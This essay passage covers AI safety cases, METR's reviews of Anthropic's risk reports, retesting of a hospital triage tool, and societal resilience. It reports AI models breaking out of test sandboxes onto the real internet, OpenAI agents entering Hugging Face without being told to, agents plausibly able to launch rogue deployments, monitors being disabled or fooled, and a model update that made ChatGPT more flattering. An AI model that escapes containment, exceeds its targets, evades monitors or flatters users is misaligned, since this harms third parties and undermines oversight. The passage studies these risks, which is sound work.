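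OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. Nobody can break a model's behaviour down into parts with known properties, as engineers can with an aircraft's wing.

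In November, OpenAI described how it reviews models at three stages: research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Before employees use a model more widely, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

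These reviews begin well before release, which is when several of the 2026 break-ins happened. But OpenAI decides whether its own models pass. It has started bringing in four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to examine its models and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

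Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar kind of argument at length, using eight numbered claims to conclude that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. To support it, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, lessons from deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models and its tests of their alignment.

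Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one only if they can fail independently. Anthropic lists two limitations that could undermine several claims at once. Models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

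These judgements are consistent. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether anyone can show that it wouldn't try to. But this argument weakens as models improve, and researchers can't reliably forecast when a model will acquire the necessary abilities. A provider that relies on its model's limitations therefore needs to make the argument again for every new version, and may have to replace it with better evidence about the model's goals.

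Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders, including deployers, would have concluded from the public report alone.

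METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI might dangerously speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data, and METR could reveal whether the company had removed anything important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) issued an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

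A safety case doesn't oblige a company to stop if its argument fails. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A safety case is more useful to regulators and customers when they know beforehand what will happen if it isn't good enough.

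### When a deployer should test again

Deployers can't do much of this work themselves, so they depend on what providers tell them. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation to help them understand what the models can and can't do. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows an exemption for free open-source models without systemic risk, so a company that downloads a smaller open model could have little information about it. When a provider does supply documentation, it goes to the company that builds the product, so a hospital that buys the product has to rely on its vendor to pass on anything important.

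Suppose a hospital uses a tool that reads a nurse's notes on each patient arriving in the emergency department and marks the patient as urgent or routine. A vendor built it by prompting a base model that runs on the provider's servers. Before adopting the tool, the hospital tested it on 2,000 past patients, 200 of whom had been urgent. A year later, the provider announces a more accurate version of the base model, and the hospital repeats the test:

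| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients marked as routine | 6 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Routine patients marked as urgent | 180 of 1,800 | 72 of 1,800 |
| Patients marked correctly | 90.7% | 95.8% |

The new version is more accurate, as the provider says, but it misses twice as many urgent patients. If the department sees 50,000 people a year and a tenth of them are urgent, the tool could miss 300 urgent patients instead of 150. The hospital's original assessment would still give the risk of missing an urgent patient as 3%.

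The hospital should check that the increase isn't just chance. Suppose the new version catches three urgent patients whom the old one missed, but misses nine whom the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 urgent cases and the same proportions, the split would be 45 to 15, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients in about ten weeks, so it could collect enough old cases fairly easily if it had planned to.

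While the hospital checks the new version, it can keep using the old one if the provider allows that, and run the new one in the background without showing its answers to staff. It could then start using the new version for a few patients at a time. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues described such gradual releases as standard practice for large systems. If the new version remains worse for urgent patients, the vendor might be able to correct it with a different prompt, which would need its own test.

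A provider may also change a model without proactively announcing it, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. The hospital could run the same 300 old cases through the tool every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. If about three answers normally change and one night 15 do, someone should find out why before morning. This check takes little effort, but it can't show whether the new answers are worse.

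A new base model isn't the only reason to test again:

| Change | Who is likely to know first | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the prompt or tools | Vendor | Repeat the test on past patients |
| The provider adds a filter that sends some requests to another model | Provider | Test the cases that the other model would handle |
| The hospital starts using the tool for children | Hospital | Start a new assessment |
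| Another hospital reports a serious error on the same base model | The other hospital or a regulator | Test for that error |

The second row describes what happened to Fable 5 when Anthropic restored it in July 2026. According to Blockport, OpenAI's framework has similar triggers for the provider, which reassesses its models every six months and revises its reports after further training or riskier integrations. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to tell it about such changes. Retesting after every small change would be too expensive, so the hospital has to decide in advance which changes need the full test and which need only the nightly check.

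### Watching the whole market

A hospital that tests its own tool carefully will still not know whether neighbouring hospitals' tools would miss the same patients. To find out, a health regulator or hospital association would first have to identify the base model each tool uses. Public maps such as Ecosystem Graphs help only where companies disclose which models their tools are built on.

Hidden links between vendors can make a market look more varied than it is. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. The inverse of that sum is the equivalent number of equal-sized companies. If five vendors each supply a fifth of a country's hospitals, the sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, equivalent to five suppliers. But if three of those vendors use the same base model, the shares by base model are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the sum is 0.44, equivalent to only about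 2.3 suppliers.

The regulator could then run the same past cases through every tool and count the patients that all of them miss. Vendors would have to give the regulator access, and it would need to repeat the test as the base models changed.

Pooled incident reports can reveal faults that no single user would notice. Suppose a base model makes a particular mistake once in every 1,000 cases, and each of 50 hospitals uses it for 1,000 cases a month. A typical hospital would see one odd result a month and may dismiss it as chance. If every hospital reported its result to a national register, the register would receive about 50 similar reports a month. Linking them to the same fault requires each report to name the base model and its version, which the hospital may not know.

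Testing itself can have a single point of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four break-ins by the company's own models, all during cybersecurity tests that the same partner had built. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An investigator who looked at only one case might have blamed the model or bad luck, and would have had less reason to check the partner's other tests.

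Anthropic found the fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. Using Claude to check Claude's own transcripts is probably the only practical way to read so many, but it could miss behaviour that the model doesn't recognise as a problem.

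If a test finds too many shared errors, hospitals could deliberately use different tools. This is worthwhile only if the tools make different mistakes and the alternatives are about as good. Moving half of a country's hospitals to a tool that misses 6% of urgent patients instead of 3% would make a nationwide failure less likely but harm more patients in an ordinary year.

Employers could also make some choices at random. Suppose ten employers use the same model, and all of them reject an applicant who scores just below the cutoff. If each employer instead gave applicants close to the cutoff a 30% chance of an interview, this applicant's chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The employers would lose little, because a score just below the cutoff is weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. They would have to draw separately, because if they all used the same software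 with the same random seed, they could still all reject the same person. Randomness would not help an applicant whom the model wrongly ranks at the bottom, and it makes much less sense in an emergency department, where a patient should get the best available judgement.

METR has gone furthest in assessing several companies together. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to examine each leading AI company periodically and combine the results into a public assessment of whether the whole industry poses a serious near-term risk of losing control of its models. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored those models.

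METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents didn't have the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change considerably within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

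According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic tested the monitoring of AI agents and was able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find doing the same very hard, because monitors that read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR also considers regular reviews of whole companies more promising than reviews of single models at release.

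The pilot depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have left without the public knowing, and could remove or anonymise its private information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies couldn't veto the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. The pilot covered only four American developers and one kind of risk, so it can't show whether a thousand hospitals would miss the same patients.

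### Preparing for harm that nobody predicts

Better assessments will still miss things, so some researchers put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central.

The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the power seriously. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative but expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes, which gives institutions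 some time to adapt. The argument develops *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping one model off the market gives limited protection. Anthropic's tests after the withdrawal of Fable 5 support this, since rival and older models found the same software flaws.

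Resilience can reduce harm even when nobody has predicted the cause. Suppose the triage tool develops a fault twice a year on average, each fault causes it to miss one extra urgent patient a day, and staff take 20 days to notice and fix it. The tool would then miss 2 × 1 × 20 = 40 extra urgent patients a year. Better testing before each update might prevent half the faults, reducing the number to 20. Nightly checks and a practised return to manual triage might cut the delay to two days, reducing the number to 4, whatever caused the faults. Doing both would reduce it to 2.

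This calculation favours resilience because staff can notice the fault and switch off the tool. It would be very different for a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because even a quick response might come too late. A provider also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In cases like these, assessment before release is very valuable even if it often fails.

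Resilience also depends partly on assessment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief period to find and fix weaknesses with AI before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. It proposes more help for defenders and stronger public institutions for testing models before deployment. Governments and companies can make better use of the period if testing has shown which abilities are coming.

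The burden of resilience often falls on people who had no say in the risk. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI hadn't instructed them to target. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept them out, but every other organisation on the internet would have needed equally good defences to be safe from the same test. OpenAI could have protected them all by finding the gap in its own containment before the test began.
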